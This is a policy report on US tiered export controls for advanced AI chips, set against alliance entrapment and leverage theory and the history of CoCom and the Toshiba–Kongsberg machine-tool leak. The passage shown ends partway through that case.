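# Tiered allied access to advanced AI chips and the risks of entrapment and leakage

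## Advanced chips and the rules on who may buy them

A tiered access system gives different classes of buyers different rights to the same technology. The United States applies one to exports of advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run large artificial intelligence models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules, first restricted these exports in October 2022, targeting China. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), such chips help a state develop weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems, and BIS believes that China wants them to overtake the armed forces of the United States and its allies.

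The United States wants to sell advanced chips to other countries, which makes it harder to keep them out of China. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promoted exports of American chips, models and software to countries that join an American "AI alliance". Each such sale puts controlled technology under another government's jurisdiction. The chips may still end up serving China, and either the buyer or the seller may gain leverage over the other. The United States may also feel bound to defend a country that hosts many American data centres, or America's enemies may want to attack it.

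### What the chips do and who supplies them

A large AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers called parameters. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies its input by these numbers and adds up the results, many billions of times. Training runs the same arithmetic over huge quantities of text and adjusts the parameters a little after each pass. The basic step is the multiply-accumulate, D = A × B + C. An ordinary processor does a few of these at a time, while an AI chip has small units that do thousands at once. The H100, which the American company NVIDIA introduced in 2022, can perform almost a quadrillion arithmetic operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

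One H100 is far too little for a large model. The chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2,000 gigabytes, so storing them alone fills 25 chips. Time is the bigger constraint. A training run of 10^25 operations would take a single H100 about 320 years at its theoretical peak speed. Ten thousand of them would take under two weeks at that speed, but longer in practice because no cluster runs at its peak.

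Each chip in a cluster does part of the work and must keep exchanging results with the others, so the links between chips matter almost as much as the chips. NVIDIA built a switching system that joins up to 256 H100s, and operators connect groups of chips into larger clusters over a data-centre network. When BIS first controlled the H100, NVIDIA made the H800, a version for China with slower links, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for a language model.

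The harm from leakage depends on how many chips a rival obtains. A few dozen smuggled chips do little for its largest models, but a few thousand working ones can help much more. A rival can also rent part of someone else's cluster, which is already assembled.

Few companies can supply advanced AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* covers the major vendors, NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei, and estimates that they have sold or delivered more than 15 million H100 equivalents of capacity. Four of the five are American. A new entrant needs a competitive design, scarce manufacturing capacity and software that developers are willing to switch to, which is especially hard to offer because of NVIDIA's long head start. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from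 63% in early 2024. So a government that wants a lot of AI computing will usually buy it from an American company or rent it from one.

### Total processing performance

To write a rule about powerful chips, BIS needs a number for power. Its measure is total processing performance (TPP), and the definition stands in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

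TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulates the chip can perform per second, in trillions. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. The factor of 2 is there because manufacturers count one multiply-accumulate as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the figure on the chip's datasheet.

For the H100 that figure is 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, but it needs a correction. A footnote on NVIDIA's datasheet explains that the number assumes "sparsity", a technique for skipping multiplications by zero, and that the rate without it is half as high. BIS counts only the rate without it:

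1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The H100 therefore has a TPP of 15,832. The result is the same at 8 bits, because the chip runs twice as fast but each number is half as long. Including bit length in the formula keeps sellers from getting a chip under the threshold by quoting its speed at another precision. Where precisions give different results, BIS uses the highest.

The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score. A second test covers smaller chips. BIS divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres to get its "performance density", and it also controls any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A 300-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 1,800 has a density of 6, so it is controlled even though its TPP is far below 4,800. Without the second test, a buyer could make up for the limit on each chip by ordering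 more, smaller chips.

Manufacturers design chips to fall just within the limits BIS sets. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how NVIDIA brought out the H800 after BIS controlled the H100 in 2022, then announced the H20 after BIS controlled the H800 in 2023. In 2025 BIS first required a licence for the H20 and then approved its sale to China, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

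### Licences, exceptions and country groups

An export licence is government permission for a particular sale abroad. Whether a seller needs one depends on the item, the country, the buyer and the use. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a threat, and a sale to one of them can need a licence even when the same sale to another buyer in that country would not. In July 2025 the American software company Cadence pleaded guilty to selling chip-design tools to a Chinese military university on the list, and paid about $213 million in penalties.

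BIS also announces in advance how it will treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial" the answer is no unless the applicant can show an unusual reason. Under case-by-case review the outcome is open. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved one class of sale from the first treatment to the second: exports from the United States to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as NVIDIA's H200. The conditions give a good idea of what a licence can carry:

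- The exporter must certify that American customers will not have to wait longer because of the sale.
- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number of units that the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave.
- The exporter must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and the buyer must screen its own customers.

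BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies located outside China, including those in partner states. On paper, a firm in Shanghai therefore has a better chance of getting an H200 than its own subsidiary in Malaysia.

A licence exception lets a seller who meets fixed conditions ship without applying for a licence. One exception, Notified Advanced Computing, covers some chips that score above 4,800 but were not designed or marketed for data centres, such as a powerful graphics card for video games.

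The rules sort countries into lists called Country Groups, which BIS publishes in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* of its regulations. Group A:5 contains close partners, including Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United Kingdom. Group D contains countries of concern, with a column for each reason: D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, and the chip rules usually name Macau alongside D:5. A country can appear in both A and D, so BIS has often written controls to cover the D countries except those also in A:5 or A:6, a further list of partners.

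BIS has combined these groups in different ways to create tiers of access. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have sorted the world into three tiers, but BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises the rule in force since 19 November 2026, which requires licences for countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5 and for five more that BIS considers likely points of diversion.

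### Chips made outside the United States

NVIDIA designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Taiwan make most of them. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia never enters the United States, so an ordinary export rule would not cover it. BIS regulates such shipments through the foreign direct product rule. *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out two tests for AI chips. The first is whether the chip is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or comes from a factory in which some essential piece of equipment is such a product. The second is where the chip is going. If the chip meets both tests, US export law applies to it as if it had been shipped from the United States. Many of these sales do not need a licence, but the seller must work out whether each one does.

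Because advanced chip factories everywhere depend on some American equipment or design software, the first test covers nearly every advanced chip. The second test used to be narrower, covering mainly the D groups and Chinese-owned companies. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule keeps a worldwide scope.

The rule dates from 1959, according to *Out of Control*, a comment in a University of Chicago law journal. BIS greatly expanded it in 2020 to stop foreign factories from making chips for Huawei with American tools. *Out of Control* argues that the rule strains international and domestic law more as it widens, and that companies are unlikely to sue over it or to win if they do. A partner government that falls out with Washington cannot simply order equivalent chips from a factory in Taiwan or South Korea, because the same licence requirement would apply there.

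### How a rival gains from a partner's chips

A rival has three ways to use chips that the United States has allowed into a partner state. In physical diversion, the chips move from an approved buyer or place to a forbidden one. In purchase by a subsidiary, a company that belongs to the rival but is located in a third country buys the chips and keeps them there. In remote access, the rival uses chips in another country's data centre over a network, without owning or importing them.

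From here on, "leakage" covers all three, and much of it has been legal. BIS closed the routes one at a time. The October 2022 controls covered shipments to China, and the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere followed on 17 November 2023. That requirement later became linked to the AI Diffusion Rule, so when BIS shelved the rule, some exporters wondered whether the requirement still applied. BIS confirmed that it did in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on 31 May.

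Until November 2026, no general export control specifically covered remote access to advanced chips. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) justifies the new control on the grounds that cloud computing had made it increasingly easy to use restricted chips through data centres in third countries. For four years, a Chinese company that could not import an H100 could therefore often rent one abroad. How much of this was lawful is now in dispute, and the law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's position on some earlier deployments "contestable".

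When a patron, the state that supplies technology or protection, opens access to a partner, the state that receives it, leakage is only one concern. Another is which side gains leverage, the ability to change the other's conduct by threatening to withhold something it needs. A supplier can cut off chips, but a partner with cheap energy, a good location or an alternative offer from China also has leverage. A third concern is whether the arrangement draws either side towards a conflict over interests that are wholly or partly somebody else's, which scholars of alliances call entrapment.

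The last question looks different depending on whether the two states have a defence treaty, which the Country Groups do not reliably show. Four of the six columns in Group A record membership of international export-control arrangements, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Switzerland, Austria and Ireland have no defence treaty with the United States, but they are in A:5 with Germany and Japan, which do. The Philippines, a treaty ally since 1951, is not in Group A.

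The United States has already promised to help its treaty allies in a war, and selling them chips adds little to that commitment. Entrapment is more likely to affect the allies, which may come under pressure to join an American contest with China that they would rather stay out of. The United States has no such treaty with Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. But billions of dollars' worth of American chips there, in data centres that American companies use, could give the United States a reason to fight even though the Senate never voted on a binding promise to defend them.

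## Alliance entrapment and technology leverage: theory and evidence

It is too early to measure how chip exports change the risk of war, and the nearest evidence comes from treaties and arms sales. Since the early 1980s, scholars have argued over how often a state that supports another is drawn into conflicts it would rather avoid. Economists and political scientists have also studied leverage, particularly when a supplier can get its way by threatening to stop supplying. Both subjects matter for the chip trade because the terms that preserve a patron's leverage can also give the patron more reason to fight.

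### Why a patron cannot remove both fears

Every state in an alliance risks entrapment in its ally's conflicts and abandonment if the ally fails to provide help it owes. Snyder (1984) argued in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* that steps to reduce one risk tend to increase the other. Firm support gives the ally less reason to drift away but also less reason to be careful, while holding back makes the ally more cautious but may lead it to look for another protector.

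Alliance commitments are difficult partly because both the enemy and the ally respond to them. A state deters an enemy by threatening to fight, and it restrains an ally by threatening not to fight on the ally's behalf. A firm, explicit commitment therefore deters the enemy better but gives the state less influence over the ally. A vague commitment gives the state more influence over the ally, which cannot count on being rescued, but the enemy may conclude that nobody will defend the ally.

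Snyder's main historical example is the decade before 1914. Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary, understood that Germany felt encircled and that closer ties between Britain, France and Russia made the feeling worse. But Britain might have lost its partners if it had conciliated Germany. When Grey finally warned Germany that Britain could not stay neutral, it was too late to change German decisions.

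How much a state fears either outcome depends largely on how much it needs its ally. In Snyder's terms, a state is directly dependent if it needs its ally's forces for its own defence, and indirectly dependent if it could defend itself alone but must keep an enemy from taking over the ally. In the Cold War, the West Europeans depended directly on American protection. The United States could survive without their armies but needed to keep the Soviet Union from dominating Europe.

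Direct dependence makes a state fear abandonment and accept more risk of entrapment to avoid it. Indirect dependence gives the weaker side bargaining power, because few will believe a patron's threat to walk away if everyone knows it badly needs to keep the partner. Chip exports can increase indirect dependence. If a Gulf state sided with China, Washington would lose more if that state had several large American data centres than if it had none.

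Shared interests ease fears of both abandonment and entrapment. An ally that defends itself by helping its patron is more likely to help, and the patron is less likely to be drawn into a conflict in which it has no stake. The ally's alternatives also matter. Snyder thought the dilemma was milder in a world of two superpowers than in Europe before 1914, because the West Europeans were very unlikely to join the Soviet Union. A chip buyer that can turn to China's Huawei has slightly more choice than they had.

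Peh, Park and Paik (2026) argue in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* that weak allies often have to worry about both entrapment and abandonment, since they have little control over the patron and may live next to the fighting. The usual view is that strong allies worry about entrapment and weak ones about abandonment. Japan in the late 1950s feared that the American bases on its soil would draw it into a war with the Soviet Union or China. Peh and colleagues studied South Korea in three crises over North Korea's nuclear programme between 1993 and 2018. In each, Seoul tried to hold Washington back without looking disloyal. It objected through the alliance's channels, sought support from other countries and dealt directly with the North.

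### How often alliances have drawn the United States into conflict

Writers on alliances often use "entanglement" and "entrapment" interchangeably, but Tongfi Kim's 2011 article *Why Alliances Entangle But Seldom Entrap States* separates them. Entanglement occurs whenever an alliance compels a state to give costly help from which it gains nothing. Entrapment is the subset of cases in which the ally's own risky or aggressive conduct brought on the conflict. A patron that goes to war after an unprovoked attack on its ally is at most entangled. The discussion below uses Snyder's wider sense of entrapment, which includes being drawn into an ally's quarrel that the patron does not share, even if the ally did nothing reckless. Emboldenment refers to the recklessness itself, when a partner takes greater risks because it expects the patron's support.

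Kim's distinction matters in practice because the two problems have different remedies. A patron can discourage emboldenment by attaching conditions to its support, but conditions on the partner's conduct don't help when an enemy attacks without provocation and the patron considers the partner too important to lose.

*The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (Beckley, 2015) examined all 188 militarised interstate disputes involving the United States from 1948 to 2010, meaning disputes in which one state threatened, displayed or used military force against another. Beckley looked for cases in which an alliance had led American leaders away from the strict pursuit of national interests. Eighteen disputes showed some sign of this, and they belonged to only five episodes: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo.

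Beckley doubted even those five cases, because in each there were other strong reasons for American involvement, Washington limited its support, or allies urged restraint. He also found at least four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which it broke a commitment or held an ally back from attacking. American governments managed the risk by writing loopholes into treaties, shirking burdensome promises and having enough allies that their demands offset one another. Beckley blames the cases of American overreach on American leaders' own habit of defining the national interest too broadly.

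This result depends heavily on how entanglement is defined. Lind (2016), in *Article Review 52*, points out that American officials in the Vietnam years argued that leaving would discredit the United States with Japan and NATO. Beckley treats this as an American mistake, since the NATO allies wanted the United States to stay out. Lind replies that this is how entanglement works, because leaders come to see the credibility of their alliances as a vital interest and then fight for it.

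Lind also objects that Beckley scrutinized only the 18 suspicious disputes and did not examine the other 170 as closely. The Korean War is among the 170, although Secretary of State Dean Acheson justified fighting there partly on the grounds of protecting American-occupied Japan and American prestige. The 18 disputes are under 10% of the total, but they include Vietnam, one of the worst American wars of the century. A count of disputes gives Vietnam the same weight as a minor naval clash.

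Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021) take a position between the two in their later research review, *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* They conclude that entanglement contributed to American involvement in the Korean, Vietnam and Libyan wars and in two Taiwan Strait crises, though never as the only cause. But they know of no war in which the United States fought for an ally or partner emboldened by the American commitment. The American record therefore shows entanglement, sometimes with very serious consequences, but little evidence of entrapment in Kim's narrow sense.

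Patrons choose their commitments, however, so the record is not a random sample. Washington has allied with states it considered risky, and according to Priebe and colleagues it tried to limit the danger with conditional terms. The low count shows what happens when a fairly careful patron picks its allies and words its promises, and it is weak evidence about a commitment that nobody drafted, such as one that grows out of a series of commercial contracts. Lind notes a bias in the other direction. A dataset of American disputes omits every war in which an ally fought and the United States stayed out, the cases that would best support Beckley.

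The Crimean War shows how a commitment without written terms can go wrong. Britain had declared for years that it wanted to preserve the "integrity and independence" of the Ottoman Empire, but no treaty obliged it to fight. Its main concern was keeping Russia away from the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. In 1853 Russia demanded a formal right to protect the empire's Orthodox Christians and occupied two Ottoman provinces. The Ottoman foreign minister, Mustafa Reshid Pasha, did not believe the empire could win alone and wanted to lure the great powers in. The Ottomans declared war, then sent a weak flotilla into the Black Sea against British advice. Russia sank it at Sinope, and within two months the British fleet had entered the Black Sea. Britain ended up fighting for Ottoman interests beyond the straits, the one interest it shared. Queen Victoria had complained beforehand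 that Britain was running the risks of a European war without having bound Turkey to any conditions.

There may now be an American case of entrapment. Jan (2026), in *A Blank Check for Israel and the War with Iran*, argues that Israel entrapped the United States in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said that Washington knew Israel would act and that an attack on American forces would follow. But Jan's article is an opinion piece from the war's second week, and the administration also cited Iran's nuclear programme and missiles. American governments had opposed both for many years, which would probably count as an American interest under Beckley's method. The case resembles 1853 in the form of the commitment. The United States has no mutual defence treaty with Israel, and in Jan's account decades of increasingly unconditional support took its place.

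### Arms sales as the nearest analogue

Israel is also the leading example of a partner that receives American weapons and no treaty. In 2015 the United States had 32 treaty allies, which together received 2% of its foreign military financing. Five countries without a treaty received over 90%, and Israel alone 55%. Yarhi-Milo, Lanoszka and Cooper (2016), in *To Arm or to Ally?*, explain the pattern by two judgments that a patron makes. It asks how far the partner's main enemy also threatens the patron, and then whether the partner can hold that enemy off by itself. The combinations give four predictions:

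| | Partner is weaker than its enemy | Partner can hold its own |
|---|---|---|
| **Highly compatible interests** | Defence pact and costly arms | Defence pact without costly arms |
| **Somewhat compatible interests** | Costly arms without an unconditional pact | Neither |

In the top right cell, arms are redundant and might tempt the partner to press its claims. In the bottom left, the patron wants the partner to survive but does not want to be drawn into its conflicts, so it sends weapons without promising to defend it. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues tested this against declassified documents from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations. Taiwan fits the theory well. It had both a treaty and costly arms while Washington regarded communist China as a shared enemy. After the United States drew closer to Beijing, it ended the alliance in 1979 but kept supplying weapons. However, the test covers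 only one patron and two partners, and neither partner had another credible protector, whereas some chip buyers do.

Supplying arms carries less risk of entrapment than signing a pact because the patron bears the burden at the start and promises nothing further. It can also adjust the supply from year to year. A pact requires little of the patron at signing, but can later force it to fight or lose its reputation for keeping its word.

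Yarhi-Milo and colleagues allow for exceptions. Transfers that are large or include offensive weapons signal stronger support, and the partner's enemy may hold the patron responsible for how the partner uses the weapons. Regular, institutionalised deliveries also create expectations, and a patron that has armed one side for years looks bad if that side loses.

By this reasoning, chips for the Gulf should be fairly safe. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues use Saudi Arabia as their example of a partner with limited compatibility, since it has security concerns, including Israel, that Washington does not share. The chip deals fit the prediction for such partners because the United States supplies valuable goods without signing a pact. Chips are safer than weapons in one respect, since they do not directly help a partner win a border war.

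Data centres differ from arms transfers in who owns them. A fighter jet belongs to the partner once the United States delivers it, so an enemy that destroys it does not damage American property. A data centre in the partner's country may still belong to an American company, employ American staff and run American customers' work. Part of the cost to the United States then lies in the future, as it does with a pact, and that cost rises with each new data centre.

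### Where leverage comes from

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic logic of trade leverage in his 1945 book *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*. Both sides gain from trade, so either can hurt the other by stopping it. One side has power over the other only if stopping would hurt the other more. That depends on how much each gains and on how slow and painful it would be for each to find a new supplier or customer. Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. By 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for one or two per cent of German trade. Germany could therefore have replaced Bulgaria much more easily than Bulgaria could have replaced Germany.

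A chip buyer resembles Bulgaria in the time it would need to adjust. A company that loses access to NVIDIA must find other processors, which are scarce, and rewrite software for them. The resemblance is weaker if the buyer's country has cheap power and capital that American companies want badly. Hirschman's test counts both sides' losses, so a supplier that considers only the buyer's will overestimate its own strength.

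*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looks at whole networks instead of pairs of traders. Global networks tend to run through a few central points, and a state with authority over one can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). The paper compares SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment instructions, with the internet. The cases differ in how much legal authority the United States has over the hub and in whether it has domestic institutions able to exploit it. The results matched the paper's expectation that a state needs both to use a hub in these ways.

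For chips, the United States has both the legal authority, under the foreign direct product rule, and an institution to use it, BIS. When BIS requires exporters to list remote users, it gains the kind of information that Farrell and Newman describe, even if it blocks no sales.

Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a position that yields a bargaining advantage, but that advantage does not guarantee compliance. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) examines when sanctions secure it. Governments impose sanctions mostly on adversaries, but adversaries seldom give in because they expect more conflict with the sender and fear that conceding now will weaken them in the next dispute and invite further demands. Allies expect fewer disputes, so they can concede with less risk, and sanctions work best against them. The evidence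 includes a statistical comparison, Russian pressure on the former Soviet republics, and American pressure on the two Koreas over nuclear weapons, where South Korea, the American ally, conceded much more readily than North Korea.

A threat to withhold chips should thus move Japan or the United Arab Emirates more readily than China. Whether Washington would make the threat is less certain, because withholding chips would hurt American sellers and could send a partner to another supplier. Jan cites two precedents for pressuring a friend, both involving Israel. In 1956 President Eisenhower threatened to cut aid and back UN sanctions, and Israel withdrew from Sinai. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush held back $10 billion in loan guarantees over settlement building, and Jan credits this with bringing Israel's prime minister to the Madrid peace conference. Priebe and colleagues found both successes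 and failures when the United States used aid to restrain a partner.

### Delivered chips and chips still to come

Both presidents threatened to withhold what Israel still expected to receive, and neither tried to recover money it had already spent. Chip suppliers face the same limit. A supplier cannot easily take back a chip installed in a partner's own data centre, and refusing to sell the partner that chip again would not deprive it of anything.

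Suppose a country has ordered 100,000 chips in five equal yearly batches. Before the first shipment, Washington can threaten to withhold all of them. After the fourth, it can withhold only 20,000, and the partner can run the other 80,000 whatever Washington thinks of its conduct. A partner that plans to do something unwelcome therefore has good reason to wait until year five. A patron that ships most of the order early, to win goodwill or to please its manufacturers, also gives up its leverage early.

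The patron keeps some leverage after it delivers the chips. Chips fail, and they depend on spare parts and software updates from the manufacturer. Newer generations also do far more work for the same electricity, so a partner that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying. The patron's leverage therefore depends on the partner's ambitions. A government content to run older models on older chips can ignore a threat that would alarm one trying to build a leading AI company.

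Two things weaken even the leverage a patron gets from controlling future supply. First, Yarhi-Milo and colleagues observe that when advanced weapons spread know-how to the buyer, the buyer may need the patron less in future. A country that learned to design its own chips would be in the same position. Second, a binding promise of future deliveries reassures the partner, but the patron can no longer threaten to withhold those deliveries without breaking its word. Snyder's point about vague commitments applies to supply contracts as much as to defence.

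The patron keeps its leverage for as long as the machines run if an American cloud company owns the data centre and rents time on it to the partner's firms. The company can then end their access at short notice, and its government may order it to. But this arrangement leaves American property on the partner's territory, where the partner can seize it and the partner's enemies can bomb it.

### An illustration with invented numbers

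The effect of that property on a decision for war is easier to see with figures, all of them fictitious. Suppose that a patron without a treaty obligation defends a partner under attack when

S + A + R > C

Here S is the strategic loss if the partner falls, and A is the value of the patron's own assets there that fighting would save. R is the damage to the patron's reputation if it stands aside, and C is the expected cost of the war. All four are in the same arbitrary units.

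| | Without data centres | With data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic stake (S) | 40 | 40 |
| Patron's own assets (A) | 0 | 50 |
| Reputation (R) | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 110 |
| Cost of war (C) | 100 | 100 |
| Patron's choice | Stays out | Defends |

The total is the patron's intervention threshold, the largest loss it will accept in a war on the partner's behalf. The data centres raise the threshold from 60 to 110. No one has signed anything and the partner's strategic value is unchanged, but the patron will now fight wars with losses between 60 and 110 that it would previously have stayed out of.

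For a treaty ally, R might be 70, which brings the total to 110 without any data centres. Adding the same 50 units of assets then changes the choice only if the war would cost between 110 and 160. This arithmetic underlies the view that chip sales add little to existing American defence commitments but could add a good deal to informal ones.

A is the weak point in the example because it covers only what fighting would save. Data centres are large, fixed and easy to hit, and Iran struck some in the Gulf in 2026. If fighting would save only three-fifths of the assets, A falls to 30 and the total to 90, and the patron stays out. A government may also care less about a company's buildings than the company does. But an attack that kills American staff could raise R, as tripwire forces are meant to do. These are small garrisons whose presence ensures that an attack on a partner kills the patron's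 own soldiers, though researchers dispute how far even they commit a government to fight.

Benson's *Constructing International Security* describes the partner's side of the problem as moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the loss. Suppose the partner is considering pressing a territorial claim against a neighbour. If the neighbour backs down, the partner gains 10. There is a 40% chance that the neighbour fights instead, in which case the partner loses 30 if it is alone and 5 if the patron joins in.

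Alone: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6

With the patron: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = +4

The partner's expected result from pressing the claim is 10p − 6, where p is its estimate of the chance that the patron will fight, so it presses the claim once p exceeds 60%. A partner that can work out the payoffs in the table above will raise its estimate when the data centres open, even if the patron has said nothing new.

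The neighbour can work this out too, and the prospect of facing the patron discourages it from fighting. Suppose the data centres cut the chance of an unprovoked attack by the neighbour from 15% to 5%. If the neighbour still resists the partner's new claim 40% of the time, war becomes more likely overall, but if deterrence reduces that resistance to 5%, war becomes less likely. The overall effect depends on whether the data centres deter the neighbour more than they embolden the partner, and the alliance studies give no general answer.

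The patron can try to keep p below 60% by staying vague, but it is hard to be vague about a stake that appears in company accounts. It can also announce that it will not help a partner that starts a fight, but it would have to follow through when the fight came. In the example, the patron would lose 110 by standing aside and 100 by fighting, whoever started the war, and the partner knows it.

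## CoCom and the Toshiba–Kongsberg leak, 1949–1994

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful technology out of communist countries. Like the chip rules, CoCom gave different countries different rights to the same goods and relied on partner governments to police their own exporters. Its best-known failure came in the 1980s, when companies in two member states, Japan and Norway, sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers.

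### Lists, vetoes and exceptions

CoCom's members were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and, near the end, Australia. CoCom had no treaty. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, calls it a "gentlemen's agreement", which created political obligations but no legal ones. Its Paris office had about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. The members kept its proceedings secret, partly to stop the Soviet Union from learning what the West considered sensitive and partly to avoid opposition at home.

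The members kept three lists of controlled goods, covering munitions, nuclear items and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The dual-use list, or International List, included equipment designed mainly for making weapons, products containing know-how that would help to make them, and anything that communist countries lacked and were unlikely to master soon. Every member had to agree before an item was added or removed.

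Controls on the International List varied in strictness. *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, a chapter of a 1987 study by the US National Academies, describes the grades. The most advanced items were under a general embargo, and a sale required an exception that every member approved. For some less strictly controlled items, the members agreed to look favourably on sales that met certain conditions, and for others 30 days' notice was enough. Under the loosest controls, a government could approve a sale by itself and report it to CoCom in its monthly statistics.

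A British company that wanted to sell a Polish hospital a computer covered by the general embargo would first apply to its own government. If London supported the sale, it would ask CoCom for an exception, which any other member could block. Members often suspected one another of objecting for commercial reasons. The United States submitted most of the requests. Europeans tended to see this as an attempt to reach the market first, while Americans tended to see it as a sign that they followed the rules more strictly. The National Academies' panel looked for evidence that Washington was abusing the process for commercial advantage and found none.

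The same veto made it hard to remove items from the lists. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, another chapter of the 1987 study, one member's objection could keep an item under control after other members had stopped believing in the restriction. Those members might then accept the rule in Paris but enforce it loosely at home.

Each country's customs officers and police enforced the controls. A seller's government could ask the buyer's government for proof of delivery and for an import certificate, which promised that the goods would not be re-exported without permission. CoCom had no penalty for a member that ignored its decisions. In 1976 the American company Cyril Bath applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Washington refused, then relented because similar presses were available from France, and asked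 CoCom for an exception. CoCom turned down the request because France had never admitted to supplying such machines. Investigators found that France had exported them without asking CoCom. According to Wrubel, the United States overlooked evasions like this until the Toshiba case because it feared that pressing its allies would break up CoCom.

### Different treatment for China and the neutrals

When Congress wrote the Export Control Act of 1949, China and the Soviet Union were both potential military adversaries. By the 1980s China had changed its foreign and economic policies, and Western governments saw less risk in selling to it. In 1983 the US Commerce Department moved China into a country group of mostly non-communist states. At the end of 1985, CoCom let each member decide on its own whether to approve sales to China of certain equipment in 27 categories of the International List.

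By contrast, CoCom stopped granting Soviet buyers exceptions to the general embargo after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, although East European countries could still get them. Some equipment that a Chinese factory could buy with one government's approval therefore still needed CoCom review if the buyer was Polish. China kept what it bought in those years and is now the main target of American chip controls.

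CoCom also sorted countries that were neither members nor targets. One of its subcommittees reviewed about 20 of them and grouped them by their attitude and the quality of their controls:

| Position | Examples |
|---|---|
| Shared CoCom's objectives | Australia, New Zealand |
| Shared its objectives but lacked adequate controls | South Korea, South Africa |
| Neutral, with some controls | Austria, Ireland, Sweden, Switzerland |
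| Did not share its objectives and had few controls | India, Malaysia, Singapore |
| Too little information | Hong Kong |
| Ideologically attached to the target countries | |

Under Section 5(k) of the US Export Administration Act, American exporters could ship to a non-member on the same terms as to a CoCom member if the non-member adopted equivalent controls. They could send less sensitive goods under a general licence, and applications for other goods were approved automatically after 15 or 30 days. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains that a country had to promise to adopt five "essential elements" of an effective control programme. Companies in other countries could also re-export American goods to a cooperating country without US permission, under a provision reproduced in Justia's *2015 US Code* (2015).

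In negotiations, the United States wanted non-members to promise not to pass on Western goods and to control their own products that matched items on CoCom's lists. By 1987, no agreement had come close to meeting all the American conditions. Austria, for example, restricted the re-export of foreign goods when the country of origin required it, but controlled Austrian goods only to prevent shortages or price swings. An Austrian company could not forward an American machine to Prague without permission, but it could sell Prague an equivalent machine of its own. Sweden and Switzerland also protected selected categories of goods that came from CoCom countries. Wrubel names all three neutrals as both channels for diversion and direct suppliers to the Soviet bloc.

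Section 5(k) was a poor bargain for a neutral state, which would have given up sales in the East in return for faster American paperwork. In 1988 Congress went further and told the president to certify countries with good export controls, so that most exports to them would need no licence. Three years later, according to the National Academies, the executive branch had not certified any country.

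The United States already sorted countries into tiers for export control. Most exports to Canada needed no licence. From January 1985 the Pentagon reviewed applications to send certain goods to 15 non-communist countries where it considered diversion especially likely. Japan and Norway belonged to CoCom, so the Pentagon had little reason to look as closely at sales by their companies.

### Eight machine tools for a Leningrad shipyard

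A submarine's propeller makes noise mainly by causing pressure changes in the water and by cutting through the wake of the hull's fins, which produces a regular sound. Around 1980 the Soviet Union learned from a spy ring led by John Walker of the US Navy that the Navy was tracking its submarines by this noise. It began looking in the West for machines that could cut smoother, more precise blades.

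The Soviet trade organisation Tekmashimport, which had links to the KGB, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. Toshiba Machine's MBP-110 milling machine could move along nine axes at once under computer control, so it could shape a propeller's complicated curves. CoCom prohibited selling the Soviet Union machine tools with three or more independent axes.

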